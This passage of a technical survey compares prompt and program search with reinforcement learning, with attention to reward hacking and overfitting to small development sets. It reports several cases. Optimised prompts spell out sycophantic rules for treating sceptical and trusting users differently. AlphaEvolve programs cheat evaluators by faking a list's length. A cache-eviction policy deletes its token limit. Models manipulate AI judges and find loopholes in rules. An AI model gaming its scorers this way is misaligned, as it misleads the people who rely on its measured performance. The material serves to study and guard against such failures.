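| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 50% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 25% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 25% |
| D | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0% |

C has the worst average, but GEPA keeps it because it scores highest on the third example. GEPA excludes D because it does not score highest on any example, even though its average equals A's.

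The rewritten prompts can be long and specific. One of Agrawal and colleagues' tasks requires two searches to answer a question. The starting prompt for the second search is only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version includes an explanation that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question involves, an instruction to search for whatever is missing, and an example in which the summary covers a small parish but the question concerns the whole region.

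Across six tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, using up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO's 24,000. A method that can raise the proxy score with so few rollouts can also exploit the proxy's errors with few rollouts, so a low rollout count doesn't show that a search has applied little optimisation pressure.

### What changes when candidates have ancestors

Unlike best-of-n, EvoPrompt and GEPA use the scores of early candidates to generate later ones. Suppose a flawed scorer gives its top score to a program with three particular edits, and a language model makes each edit with 1% probability. Best-of-n from the starting program needs about a million candidates to find one with all three edits. If each edit raises the score a little, a search that keeps every improvement needs fewer than 200. If the edits do nothing until all three are present, this search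 has no such advantage.

Reinforcement learning also accumulates small gains, as in the stock-phrase example. Prompt search can in addition jump. The language model that rewrites a GEPA prompt reads the scorer's messages, so it can work out what the scorer rewards and write that down, even if no earlier candidate did anything similar. One sentence can then change behaviour on every input. Suppose an instruction raises the frequency of some behaviour from 0.1% to 95%. The policy has then moved at least

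0.95 × ln(0.95/0.001) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.999) = 6.4 nats

from where it started. Best-of-n needs about 1,600 candidates per input to move that far, while the prompt search may have tried only a handful of rewrites. The formula that converts n into KL divergence therefore has no counterpart here, and the divergence has to come from measurements on the final prompt's outputs.

Candidates can inherit problems as well as improvements. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA from a defective prompt for the GSM8K mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. They attribute the drop to a process that diagnoses failures and rewrites the prompt without making its hypotheses explicit, and propose separating diagnosis from rewriting.

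### Exploits in plain words

If a prompt search finds a way to exploit a scorer, that strategy must appear somewhere in the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested whether people could identify the strategy by reading the prompt. They ran GEPA and reinforcement learning on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards.

| Setting | Task | Flaw in the reward |
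|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions | Half the questions come with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favours following it |
| Targeted sycophancy | Reply to simulated users with false or speculative ideas | The reward favours agreeing with users who have trusted AI advice uncritically in the past |
| Word chain | Build a chain of linked words and criticise it | An AI grader reads the criticism, so admitting a fault can lower the score |

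In all three settings, most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the strategy explicitly. One prompt from the sycophancy setting begins by explaining how to "maximize reward", then gives rules for sorting users into sceptics and believers and replying differently to each. This is direct evidence that the rewriting model had inferred how the scorer worked. The strategy appeared less consistently in the reasoning of models that hacked at similar rates after reinforcement learning. In the sycophancy setting, their reasoning very rarely mentioned treating the two groups differently.

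The comparison somewhat favours prompts. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks on which a model can hack without reasoning about it first, so a trained model had little need to write the strategy down. All three flaws can also be described in a sentence or two, whereas a learned reward model's preference for a certain prose style might be much harder to put into words.

They then had a language model delete only the passages that described hacking. Generally, the proxy score and hacking rate fell and the true score rose. The original and edited prompts come from the same search, with the same number of rollouts, but the gap between proxy and true scores differs, so search effort alone cannot predict it. This edit has no simple equivalent for weights, where the same numbers encode both useful lessons and exploits.

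Editing did not always remove all of the hacking. Some prompts kept examples of the unwanted behaviour, or instructions that led to it indirectly. In the sycophancy setting, an instruction to use certain scientific jargon tended to make the model endorse the user's belief. In the hinted setting, telling the model it was interacting with a grading script made it copy the suggested answer more often. Someone reading these lines in isolation could easily miss their effect. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader would catch most of these remnants, and their paper also develops a way to shorten prompts so there is less to read.

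A readable prompt can also omit an exploit that the model used from the start. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often skipped the self-criticism even before optimisation, so GEPA did not need to add an instruction to skip it. The researchers had to strengthen the task's instructions before the flaw in the reward became visible.

In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached. Part of the shortfall seems to come from difficulty finding good strategies, because GEPA did better when the researchers showed it sample answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, even without that model's reasoning. The examples closed only part of the gap, and the rest may be partly due to strategies that are hard to express in words. A developer who reads an optimised prompt to learn what a reward encourages could miss these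 strategies.

### Four optimisers with equal budgets

The most direct comparison between search and reinforcement learning comes from SocioHack, a benchmark of 72 simulated systems of rules by Liu, Mou and colleagues. In each one, a model proposes a plan that should score well under the rules, without being told to look for loopholes. A simulator built on a larger model, Gemini-3-flash, translates the plan into a fixed list of actions and calculates the outcome score.

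Thirty-two of the environments reconstruct real regulations as they stood before authorities amended them to close loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 set those cases in invented worlds. The main result is the share of known loopholes each method found with 60 rollouts per environment.

| Method | Historical rules | Synthetic rules | Fictional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
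| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Best-of-n ran all 60 rollouts in one pass, while iterated prompting and reinforcement learning ran ten rounds of six. After each round, the researchers added rules to close the loopholes found, and later plans that broke these rules earned nothing. Only reinforcement learning changed the weights. Methods with equal rollouts still used different amounts of computation, because reinforcement learning also had to update the weights and EvoPrompt also had to call a model to write new prompts.

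Reinforcement learning was clearly ahead on historical rules, level with EvoPrompt on synthetic rules and well behind best-of-n on fictional rules. With all 72 environments weighted equally, reinforcement learning averaged 56%, EvoPrompt 55%, best-of-n 53% and iterated prompting 46%.

#### What "loopholes found" measures

For each environment, the researchers had a list of amendments that would close the known loopholes. A loophole counts as found if at least one of a method's plans exploits it. One plan can exploit several loopholes, and in one environment a single plan exploited nine out of ten. A method can therefore raise its share of loopholes found with a few plans that each exploit many. The share for best-of-n counts all the plans it found, not just the top-scoring one, so it reflects the variety of the 60 samples more than the quality of the top-scoring plan.

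The measure also doesn't capture the gap between proxy and true scores. SocioHack's proxy is the simulated outcome score, and the true score would be how well a plan serves the purpose of the rules, which nobody measured. A method could find few loopholes but exploit one to an extreme, or find many and gain little. When the researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five historical environments, the outcome score mostly peaked early while the number of discovered loopholes kept growing.

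The known loopholes also include only those that somebody noticed, so a plan that matches none of them may be a new discovery or simply a bad plan. Reinforcement learning had the highest share of unmatched plans on all three sets, from 12.8% to 34.2% with near-duplicates removed. Liu, Mou and colleagues caution that such plans need a feasibility check before being treated as discoveries.

#### Whether weight updates made the difference

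Liu, Mou and colleagues attribute the result on historical rules to the weight updates. Iterated prompting, which faced the same growing list of rules but did not update the weights, found 18 percentage points fewer of the loopholes. Their tables also give the share of loopholes covered by the first plan that each method discovered, which complicates this explanation.

| Method, historical rules | First plan | All plans | Gain |
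|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 33.75% | 53.75% | 20.0 points |
| Iterated prompting | 31.87% | 42.81% | 10.9 points |
| EvoPrompt | 43.44% | 53.44% | 10.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37% | 61.25% | 16.9 points |

Reinforcement learning led best-of-n by 10.6 points after one plan but by only 7.5 points at the end. If that first plan usually came from an early round, few weight updates can have contributed to it. The comparison with iterated prompting is better evidence that the weight updates helped, since reinforcement learning's lead there grew from 12.5 points to 18.4.

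The experiment also tested KL penalties on three of the historical environments. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning found 70% of the known loopholes. With penalties of five different strengths, it found between 67% and 73%, with no trend. Ten updates may not have moved the policy far enough for a penalty to restrain it. Sampling less randomly lowered the share most, to 57%, because it gave training less varied plans to learn from.

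The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of optimiser. Reinforcement learning on four other open models found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes, a smaller share than best-of-n found with the main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

#### The model that judges

Gemini-3-flash ran the simulation, wrote the new rules and labelled whether a plan matched an amendment. To check these labels, two people labelled 100 pairs of plans and amendments, and a third settled their disagreements. The model's labels matched the final ones on 93 pairs, a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.86. The two people had agreed with each other on only 83 pairs, so deciding what counts as the same loophole takes considerable judgement.

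Small error rates per pair can add up, because a loophole counts as found after a single match. Suppose the judge wrongly matches an unrelated plan to an amendment 3% of the time. If a method produces ten unrelated plans and the errors are independent, the amendment will count as found 26% of the time. A method that produces more plans has more chances of a false match. All 100 pairs came from the historical rules, so the check does not cover the two sets where the order of the methods changes.

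The simulator is also a proxy, and EvoPrompt may have exploited it. On historical rules, the judge rated EvoPrompt's plans the most severe in their effects, at 2.9 on a scale of 1 to 4, but by far the least feasible, at 1.9 compared with 2.8 for reinforcement learning. Liu, Mou and colleagues suspect that the severity came from invented institutional details. If the simulator accepted such details, a search that keeps whatever scores highest would accumulate them.

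The researchers report that the policy could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and they offer this as evidence that the plans exploited the rules and not the simulator. But selection does not depend on prediction, because EvoPrompt only needs some children to contain an invention that happens to score well, and it then selects those children by their scores.

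#### Why the order changes

Liu, Mou and colleagues point out that the planted cases focus on a single loophole, whereas real regulations have several that interact. Once a method finds the planted loophole, it gains little from adapting further. With 60 rollouts, best-of-n has a 95% chance of finding a loophole that the initial policy exploits in one plan in 20, but only a 6% chance if the policy exploits it in one plan in 1,000. Adaptive methods should therefore help most with loopholes that the initial policy rarely exploits and that a search can approach in steps.

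This explains why reinforcement learning might lose its lead on planted cases, but not why best-of-n trails it by 8 points on synthetic rules and leads it by 8 on fictional ones. The two sets have the same structure and scoring and equivalent loopholes, and differ only in the story around them. From the synthetic set to the fictional one, best-of-n rose by 16 points, EvoPrompt by 7 and iterated prompting by 4, while reinforcement learning stayed the same.

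The initial policy may write more cautious plans when the rules resemble those of real institutions. When the researchers asked directly for loopholes, the model refused much more often on the synthetic rules than on the fictional ones. Training could overcome this caution, but plain sampling can only reproduce it. The judge may also match plans differently in invented settings. SocioHack does not distinguish between these possibilities.

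Chance could also account for part of the change. With 20 environments in a set, one environment that goes from no loopholes found to all of them moves the average by 5 points. The tables give no margins of error.

A further experiment shows that the result depends on what counts as the budget. Policies trained only on historical rules found over 15 points more of the planted loopholes than policies trained on the planted cases. This puts the historically trained policies at about 67% or above, ahead of every method in the table. Those figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint, and the training used many rollouts on other rules. Even so, the weights transferred a general skill from one set of rules to another, which an evolved population of plans for one set of rules has no obvious way to do.

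### Programs that exploit their evaluators

When the candidates are programs, the scorer is usually a program too, and a candidate can interfere with the scoring. AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent from Google DeepMind, starts from a problem description, a simple program and an evaluation function. Language models propose changes to the program, and the evaluation function scores each version. The agent cannot edit the evaluation function, but it controls everything the function receives.

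Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The paper describes reward hacking as a frequent failure but gives no count. One participant described a program that defined its own kind of list and changed how that list reported its length. An evaluation function that checks the length of such a list gets whatever value the program returns. Another participant said that often, when they thought a run "was doing well, it was cheating".

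Before each search began, a critique agent looked for known ways to cheat and caught common ones, but new ones still emerged during the runs. Participants often launched a short exploratory run, looked at what it exploited, corrected the evaluation function and started again. They relied more on pictures of the mathematical objects the code produced than on the code itself, which could exceed 1,000 lines. The pictures let them judge the true score without using the evaluation function.

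Mathematicians also had to change scores that gave the search too little guidance. In one case the score counted hyperplanes, so almost every change to a construction left it the same. The participant and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit to constructions that nearly worked, with a heavy penalty for whatever they missed. Partial credit lets the search reach a distant solution in small steps, but it also creates more ways to score well without solving the problem, so the size of the penalty mattered.

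Held-out examples don't protect against this kind of flaw, as a search for memory-saving rules shows. While a language model processes a long text, it stores data about every token in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model's weights. An eviction policy decides which tokens to drop. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved such policies and scored each by how well the model answered questions with the reduced cache. One mutation deleted the code that limited how many tokens to keep. The resulting policy kept them all, so the model lost no cached data and the score was artificially high.

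Three quarters of a candidate's score in this system came from a second, held-out set of questions. A policy that keeps the whole cache does well on any set of questions, so more data would still have favoured it. The researchers instead made the evaluator check the output before scoring it. A policy that selects individual tokens must now return exactly the permitted number, without duplicates, or it is marked invalid and gets no score.

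Another failure in the same project involved no cheating. The search scored policies while they dropped 12% of the cache, and at that level one evolved policy scored 85.5 on RULER, a test of long-text processing. It fell about 20 points behind existing methods when it had to drop 25%, and about 40 points behind at 83%. The score was accurate for mild compression, but the researchers wanted a policy for severe compression. They changed the compression level used for scoring and redesigned the features that candidates could use. The new starting program scored about 91.2 while dropping 83% of the cache, and evolution then added only about 0.2, so nearly all of the improvement came from people correcting the proxy and the search space.

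When a language model is part of the scoring process, the search can exploit that model too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, cites work by Pourcel and colleagues in which language models manipulated a labelling system to raise their apparent performance. Checks on output format, like the one in the cache project, cannot stop a candidate from manipulating the judge with well-formed text.

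### How one flawed winner spreads

In an evolving population, a program that exploits the scorer can pass the exploit to its children, whereas under best-of-n an exploiting response affects only one prompt. Suppose ten programs all score 0.5, and a mutation turns one of them into an exploit that scores 1.0. The search draws two parents independently, with probability proportional to their scores, and each child copies the relevant code from one of them at random. A child with the exploit replaces a program without it, but a child without the exploit cannot replace a program that has it.

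| Programs with the exploit | Chance that the next child inherits it |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 18% |
| 3 of 10 | 46% |
| 5 of 10 | 67% |
| 9 of 10 | 95% |

The exploit scores twice as much as an honest program and, on average, takes over the whole population within 19 children. If it scored ten times as much, it would need 11. A search that generates thousands of candidates produces nearly all of them after that point, refining the exploit.

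The population cannot easily recover. A mutation that removes the exploit halves the score, so the search discards the child. The search would also discard a real improvement that raised a program without the exploit from 0.5 to 0.7. Crossover no longer helps, because both parents carry the exploit.

GEPA's selection rule preserves honest lineages when an exploit works on only some examples, but eliminates them when it works on every example. If a new prompt in the earlier example scores 1.0 on all four examples, it beats every other prompt on each one, and all later rewrites descend from it. If it scores 1.0 on the first two and 0.1 on the others, GEPA chooses it half of the time, but B and C can still be selected. Its average is 0.55, so GEPA would still return B.

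Correcting the scorer in the middle of a run does not change the scores it has already assigned. SocioHack's published procedure for EvoPrompt scores each new child under the current rules but includes no step for rescoring older members. A plan that exploited a loophole the researchers had since closed could therefore keep its high score and continue to be used as a parent, unless the code handled rescoring separately.

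## Overfitting to small development sets

In the earlier example of twenty equally good prompts, finite-sample error alone made the winner score 12 points too high. This inflation depends on how many prompts are compared, how many examples they are scored on and how correlated the prompts' errors are.

### How much the winner's score is inflated

Suppose a search produces 50 prompts for a classification task, all with a true accuracy of 65%, and scores each on 24 examples. One prompt's measured accuracy has a standard error of

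√(0.65 × 0.35 / 24) = 9.7 percentage points.

The highest of 50 independent, normally distributed values lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors are independent, the winner therefore appears about 22 points better than it is. (An exact count of whole answers, without the normal approximation, gives about 21.)

In practice, the prompts are scored on the same 24 examples and fail on many of the same ones, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, three quarters of the error variance is shared, which moves all the scores together and doesn't affect which prompt wins. The remaining quarter has half the standard deviation, so the winner's inflation falls to about 11 points. The shared part can still shift every prompt's score by about 8 points in either direction, whether or not the prompt was selected.

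For k prompts whose errors have standard deviation σ, the average inflation is at most

σ × √(2 ln k).

To see why, take any positive t. The average of exp(t × largest error) is at most the sum of the k separate averages, which is k × exp(t²σ²/2) for normal errors. Taking logarithms and dividing by t bounds the average largest error by (ln k)/t + tσ²/2, and t = √(2 ln k)/σ makes this bound smallest. Because σ shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, the inflation does too, while it grows only with the square root of log k. With independent errors and a true accuracy of 65%, the inflation in percentage points is:

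| Prompts compared | 24 examples | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 | 5 |
| 200 | 27 | 13 | 6 |

Real prompts differ in quality, so noise in the scores also leads to worse choices. Suppose the true accuracies of the 50 prompts vary around 65% with a standard deviation of 5 points. On 24 examples, the highest-scoring prompt scores about 25 points above average, but its true accuracy is only about 5 points above average. On 500 examples, the winner scores about 12 points above average, and its true accuracy is about 10 points above average.

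### What adaptive search adds

The calculation assumes that someone wrote all 50 prompts before scoring any of them. A search that uses earlier scores can overfit much faster. Suppose the answers to 500 yes-or-no questions are coin flips, so nobody can truly do better than 50%. The best of 100 random answer sheets will score about 56%. If every sheet that scored below half is reversed and all 100 then vote on each question, the combined sheet scores about 64%. With 400 sheets, it scores about 76%, while the best single sheet reaches only 57%. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this sort on machine learning competition leaderboards.

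Prompt search can overfit more directly, because a rewriting model that reads an example can copy its answer into the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues tell GEPA's rewriting model to pick out any specialised facts that the examples reveal and write them into the new prompt, which encourages this copying. GEPA limits the damage by using only the scores from its validation examples (the Pareto set) and hiding their text from the rewriting model.

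When prompts are selected on scores alone, a prompt can pass by chance. In the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, a rewritten prompt first had to pass a test on a batch of only three examples. If the old and new prompts both have a true accuracy of 65% and their errors are independent, the new one passes a third of the time.

One remedy is to restrict what a search can learn from its scores. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) puts a filter between the analyst and the held-out data. For each candidate, the filter compares the average score on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they disagree, it returns the held-out average with added noise, and it can do this only a limited number of times. The same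 held-out set can then check a great many candidates, provided that few of them overfit. The noise limits how much information about the held-out examples can reach the final choice, and the amount of that information gives a general bound on overfitting.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It announces a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 5 points, a climb from 50% to 100% produces at most ten announcements, so participants learn little about the hidden examples however often they submit. For k submissions and m examples, the error in the announced best score is at most of the order of

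(log(km) / m)^(1/3).

The bound holds even if participants adapt to every announcement, but it is only useful with a lot of data. For 50 submissions and 24 examples, the expression is 0.67, which is too large to be a useful guarantee for an accuracy between 0 and 1.

Overfitting is harmless when the development set contains every task of interest. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to write faster programs for graphics processors. They found improvements and compared candidates on the same 35 tasks, which were the only ones the programs needed to solve.

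### A tie on 24 examples

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) shows how little a very small development set can distinguish between prompts. Ji studied a panel of three AI agents (a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert) that judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. A GEPA-style search rewrote the agents' prompts using 24 development examples, and Ji then tested the resulting prompts on 120 held-out examples.

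| Prompts | Development set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% (15 of 24) | 53.33% |
| Rewritten sceptic | 66.7% (16 of 24) | 59.17% |
| Rewritten domain expert | 66.7% (16 of 24) | 50.83% |

The two rewrites tied on the development set, each beating the original prompt by one answer. On the held-out set they differed by 8.34 points, with one better than the original and the other worse. A Ladder that required an improvement of at least two answers would have accepted neither. If errors are independent, an 8-point difference between two prompts needs nearly 300 examples to reach twice its standard error.

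The original prompts also scored 9 points lower on the held-out set than on the development set, although no search had produced them. A drop from development to held-out score therefore does not by itself measure overfitting. Measuring it requires scoring the starting prompt on both sets and comparing the optimised prompt's gain over it on the development set with the gain on the held-out set.

Comparing many prompts on the held-out set reintroduces the selection problem. Ji compared seven alternatives on that set. The sceptic's rewrite corrected seven answers and made no correct answers wrong, which has a probability of 1/64 if changes in either direction are equally likely. Multiplying by seven for the number of alternatives gives about 0.11, too high to rule out luck. A gain of 5.00 points on a second set of 120 examples is some further evidence, but repeated runs of the original prompts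 differed by about 3.3 points. Ji describes the result as exploratory. In all seven corrected cases, the panel had abstained, which the metric counts as an error, and the new prompt made it give a verdict.

### An answer key that earned nothing

A search on an equally small set can still find a real improvement. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA on an agent that searches news articles and writes a report with citations. The reward, between 0 and 1, is zero if the answer is wrong and otherwise depends on citation quality. They used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for the final test, with no topics shared between sets. They repeated the search three times.

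| Run | Validation gain | Held-out gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.03 |

All three held-out gains were statistically significant, but each was smaller than the corresponding gain on the validation set. In the first run, the winning prompt scored 0.874 on validation and 0.781 on the test, while the original scored 0.672 and 0.702. The gain therefore fell from 0.202 on validation to 0.079 on the test. About three quarters of that drop came from the winner's inflated validation score, and the rest from the original's low validation score.

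The winning prompt's gain does not seem to come from memorisation, although nearly half of the prompt, by word count, was an answer key that paired training questions with their answers and sources. Lumer and colleagues tested whether the key helped by running the prompt on the exact 24 training questions. It gained only 0.090 there, about the same as on unseen topics, and the share of correct answers did not change. The key also could not directly answer questions in the validation set, because they covered different topics.

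They attribute the exaggeration to selection on a small set with a noisy AI judge, and its size is consistent with that explanation. Based on the variation across test tasks, a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The difference in the first run is just under two standard errors, and the search had picked the best of six rewrites.

The role of the judge is less clear. In a separate experiment, Lumer and colleagues scored every answer three times and averaged the results. This made outcomes more consistent across runs but did not narrow the gap between validation and held-out gains, which was 0.049, compared with 0.043 for single scoring. With only two runs per setting, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that variation between tasks, which repeated scoring cannot reduce, matters more than an inconsistent judge.

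Held-out tasks also cannot correct for a judge's bias, because the same judges score them. Lumer and colleagues compared the judge of factual support with one human on 45 citations. The two agreed on 80%, and in most of the disagreements the judge accepted a source that was on topic but did not support the claim. A judge from another company measured a larger gain on 12 tasks than the original judges did, which is evidence against a bias towards models from the same family.

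### When the optimised prompt is worse than the original

Singh (2026) reports in *MAGE* that a reimplementation of GEPA lowered scores on difficult arithmetic problems. The original prompt scored 62.4% on 50 test examples, while the prompts GEPA produced from 30 training examples averaged 34.0%. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting, since a few similar failures among 30 examples can push the prompt towards a narrow strategy.

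The scores on the training examples complicate that explanation. The original prompt solved only 10 of the 30 training problems. If its true accuracy were 62.4%, the chance of such a low score would be about one in a thousand, so the training and test problems, or the way the experiment scored them, probably differed. After the first round of one run, the new prompt solved 11 training problems, or 36.7%, close to the average test score for prompts of its kind. The gain of one training problem therefore did not reveal a large loss elsewhere. This differs from the usual pattern, in which a high training score is followed by a low test score.

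On a set of logic puzzles, prompts optimised by the same procedure averaged 79.2%, the same as the original. On the arithmetic problems, a prompt with step-by-step instructions for mathematics reached 70.0% without any search. Singh concludes that with so few examples, a good starting structure matters more than the choice of optimiser.

### Validation gaps in larger studies

Agrawal and colleagues compared each optimiser's best validation score with its final test score and reported a smaller gap for GEPA's instructions than for prompts that rely on worked examples. Wan and colleagues had earlier found that worked examples generalised better, but Agrawal and colleagues suggest that newer models follow written instructions more reliably.

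Agrawal and colleagues' validation sets were also much larger than those in the studies above. Three of the six tasks had 300 validation examples, so one prompt's score has a standard error of about 3 points instead of 10. Scoring candidates on the validation set uses most of GEPA's rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues propose using smaller sets to save rollouts, but this would also inflate the winning candidate's score more.

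A large validation set did not prevent every loss. IFBench tests whether a model obeys constraints on its output, and its test set uses kinds of constraint that appear in neither training nor validation. With the Qwen3 8B model, GEPA raised the test score from 36.90% to 38.61%, but the version that also merges prompts lowered it to 28.23%. More validation examples of the old kinds of constraint might not have revealed this loss. With MIPROv2, an optimiser that chooses instructions and worked examples together, the score on AIME mathematics problems fell from 27.33% to 20.00%. That search had only 45 validation problems, and the test had 30 problems with five attempts at each, so both scores are noisy.

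Other results suggest that much of what GEPA learns is general. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini. These prompts improved the average score by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 mini itself. Prompts fitted mainly to the quirks of one model would not transfer so well.

In program search, too, a shortfall on the test can have more than one cause. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and here detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One of the designs outperformed the baseline probes, with a bootstrap probability above 95%. They deliberately made all their test sets different from the training and validation data. The validation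 data cover only two of the nine kinds of error measured in testing, and leave out long inputs and jailbreaks. Any shortfall on the test would therefore combine sampling error with the effect of different inputs.

Kramár and colleagues also trained many copies of the same probe from different random starting weights. They then selected among the copies and found probes that did better on both the validation and the test data. The copies evidently differed enough in true quality that selection was not based only on noise.

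### Why the results conflict

How much a search improves the true score depends partly on how much room the starting prompt leaves for improvement. The deep-research agent had faults that general rules could fix, such as citing pages outside the collection or attaching one citation to several claims. Lumer and colleagues removed the answer key from the winning prompt and kept only the general rules. On 100 held-out tasks, this shorter prompt gained 0.047 and the full prompt gained 0.083, but neither the 0.047 gain nor the difference between the two gains was statistically significant. Ji's panel had less room to improve through wording, since 49 of the 120 held-out examples stayed wrong under every prompt tested.

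Results also depend on the model that writes the prompts and the feedback it receives. Lumer and colleagues used GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting and told it separately whether links worked, whether sources were relevant and whether they supported the claims. When they replaced this feedback with a single number, validation performance still rose by 0.040, but held-out performance fell by 0.021. With the detailed feedback, held-out performance rose by 0.075. Singh's main experiments used GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, for only three rounds.

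Long prompts give a search more room for special cases. In Lumer and colleagues' first run, the planning agent's prompt grew from 679 words to 2,536 in the winning candidate. A later version with 3,261 words scored lower on validation. But length alone is a poor warning sign of overfitting, because the winning prompt was more than three times as long as the original and still improved performance on new topics. These studies differ in task, model, feedback and noise, so we cannot tell from them which factor accounts for most of the disagreement.

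### Why prompts might overfit little

Theory offers a reason to expect less overfitting than the vast number of possible prompts suggests. For k prompts chosen in advance, a standard argument shows that with probability 1 − δ, every prompt's true error rate is at most its measured error rate plus

√(ln(k/δ) / (2m)),

where m is the number of examples. A search over free text has no short list of prompts, but some prompts are far more predictable than others. Before seeing the data, one can give every possible prompt a weight, so that the weights sum to at most 1. The formula then holds with 1/weight in place of k. A language model supplies such weights through the probability it assigns to each text, so short, natural prompts get tighter bounds.

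Akinwande and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to obtain tight bounds for image classification with plenty of data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) extends it to small data sets by first giving the language model a sentence about the task. When told that the prompt concerns hate speech, the model assigns "Is this hate speech?" a probability of about one in 36 million, which is far higher than that of most texts of the same length.

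The experiments tested the idea on online comments labelled as hate speech or not. Some searches minimised the training error, and others minimised the bound on the error rate. A bound above 1 is useless, since no error rate can exceed 1. The reported bounds depend on how many examples each search used, so the last column shows them recalculated for 160 examples.

| Prompt | Training error | Test error | Reported bound | Bound at 160 examples |
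|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten question | 17.5% | 14.5% | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| Long definition, tuned for accuracy | 8.7% | 14.1% | 1.63 | 0.95 |
| "Is this hate speech?", tuned for the bound | 13.1% | 11.2% | 0.468 | 0.468 |

The prompt tuned for accuracy had the lowest training error, but it did barely better than the handwritten question on the test. The short prompt did better on the test than in training. This supports the idea that a preference for natural prompts reduces overfitting, although the differences in test error are small and come from a single data set.

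The guarantee itself is weak. If the measured error is e, the published formula for the bound is

e + √(2ec) + 2c, where c = (ln(1/weight) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m.

For the best prompt, c is 0.143 and the formula gives 0.61. The reported 0.468, like the other figures for 160 examples, matches a version of the formula whose last term is c instead of 2c. A guarantee of at most 61% errors is weak, since tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question would give 50% errors on average. The prompt's actual error rate was 11.2%.

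The theory is even less informative about the long prompts that GEPA produces. The winning prompts for the deep-research agent had 3,611 words in total. Even if a language model predicted them so well that each word added only 1 nat to ln(1/weight), the simple bound would add more than 8 to the error rate on 24 examples. Reducing this addition to 0.1 would take about 180,000 examples. Yet those prompts improved performance on new topics, so a useless bound does not mean that a prompt has overfitted.

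### Overfitting to one kind of task

All these guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the development set. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) study what happens when they do not, and call the failure distributional overfitting. The prompt improves on its training examples, while its disadvantage on related but different inputs grows. It may still do well on new examples from the original source, so an ordinary held-out set would not reveal the problem. More examples of the same kind would not fix it, which makes it closer to misspecification than to finite-sample error.

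Fu and colleagues attribute the overfitting to long prompts full of narrow rules. They describe a prompt's inefficiency as its length in tokens multiplied by 1 minus the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. In a counting task, a rule to list every item before counting applies to all inputs, but a rule to treat tomatoes as vegetables applies to few. Their method, TextReg, discards feedback that concerns only particular examples and requests a shorter or more general rewrite when a prompt becomes too long or narrow.

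They optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and on grade-school arithmetic, then tested them on puzzles with five or seven objects and on other arithmetic sets. The comparison included TextGrad, an optimiser that revises prompts using written criticism, and a fixed prompt that asks the model to reason step by step. A selection of the results shows how much the outcome varied:

| Test model | Test task | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
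|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Deduction, five objects | 57.0% | 46.1% | 57.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Arithmetic (SVAMP) | 90.4% | 80.6% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Deduction, five objects | 52.6% | 42.1% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tracking, seven objects | 48.5% | 66.7% | 76.6% |

TextGrad did worse than the fixed prompt in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task, and better in 7, with some large losses and some large gains. The experiment changed the model as well as the task, since the prompts came from a search with Qwen2.5-7B and were tested on four other models. Some of the losses may therefore reflect instructions that suited a different model. TextReg did not always beat the fixed prompt, but it usually did better than TextGrad, which suggests that shorter, more general rules transfer better.

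### Reinforcement learning on few prompts

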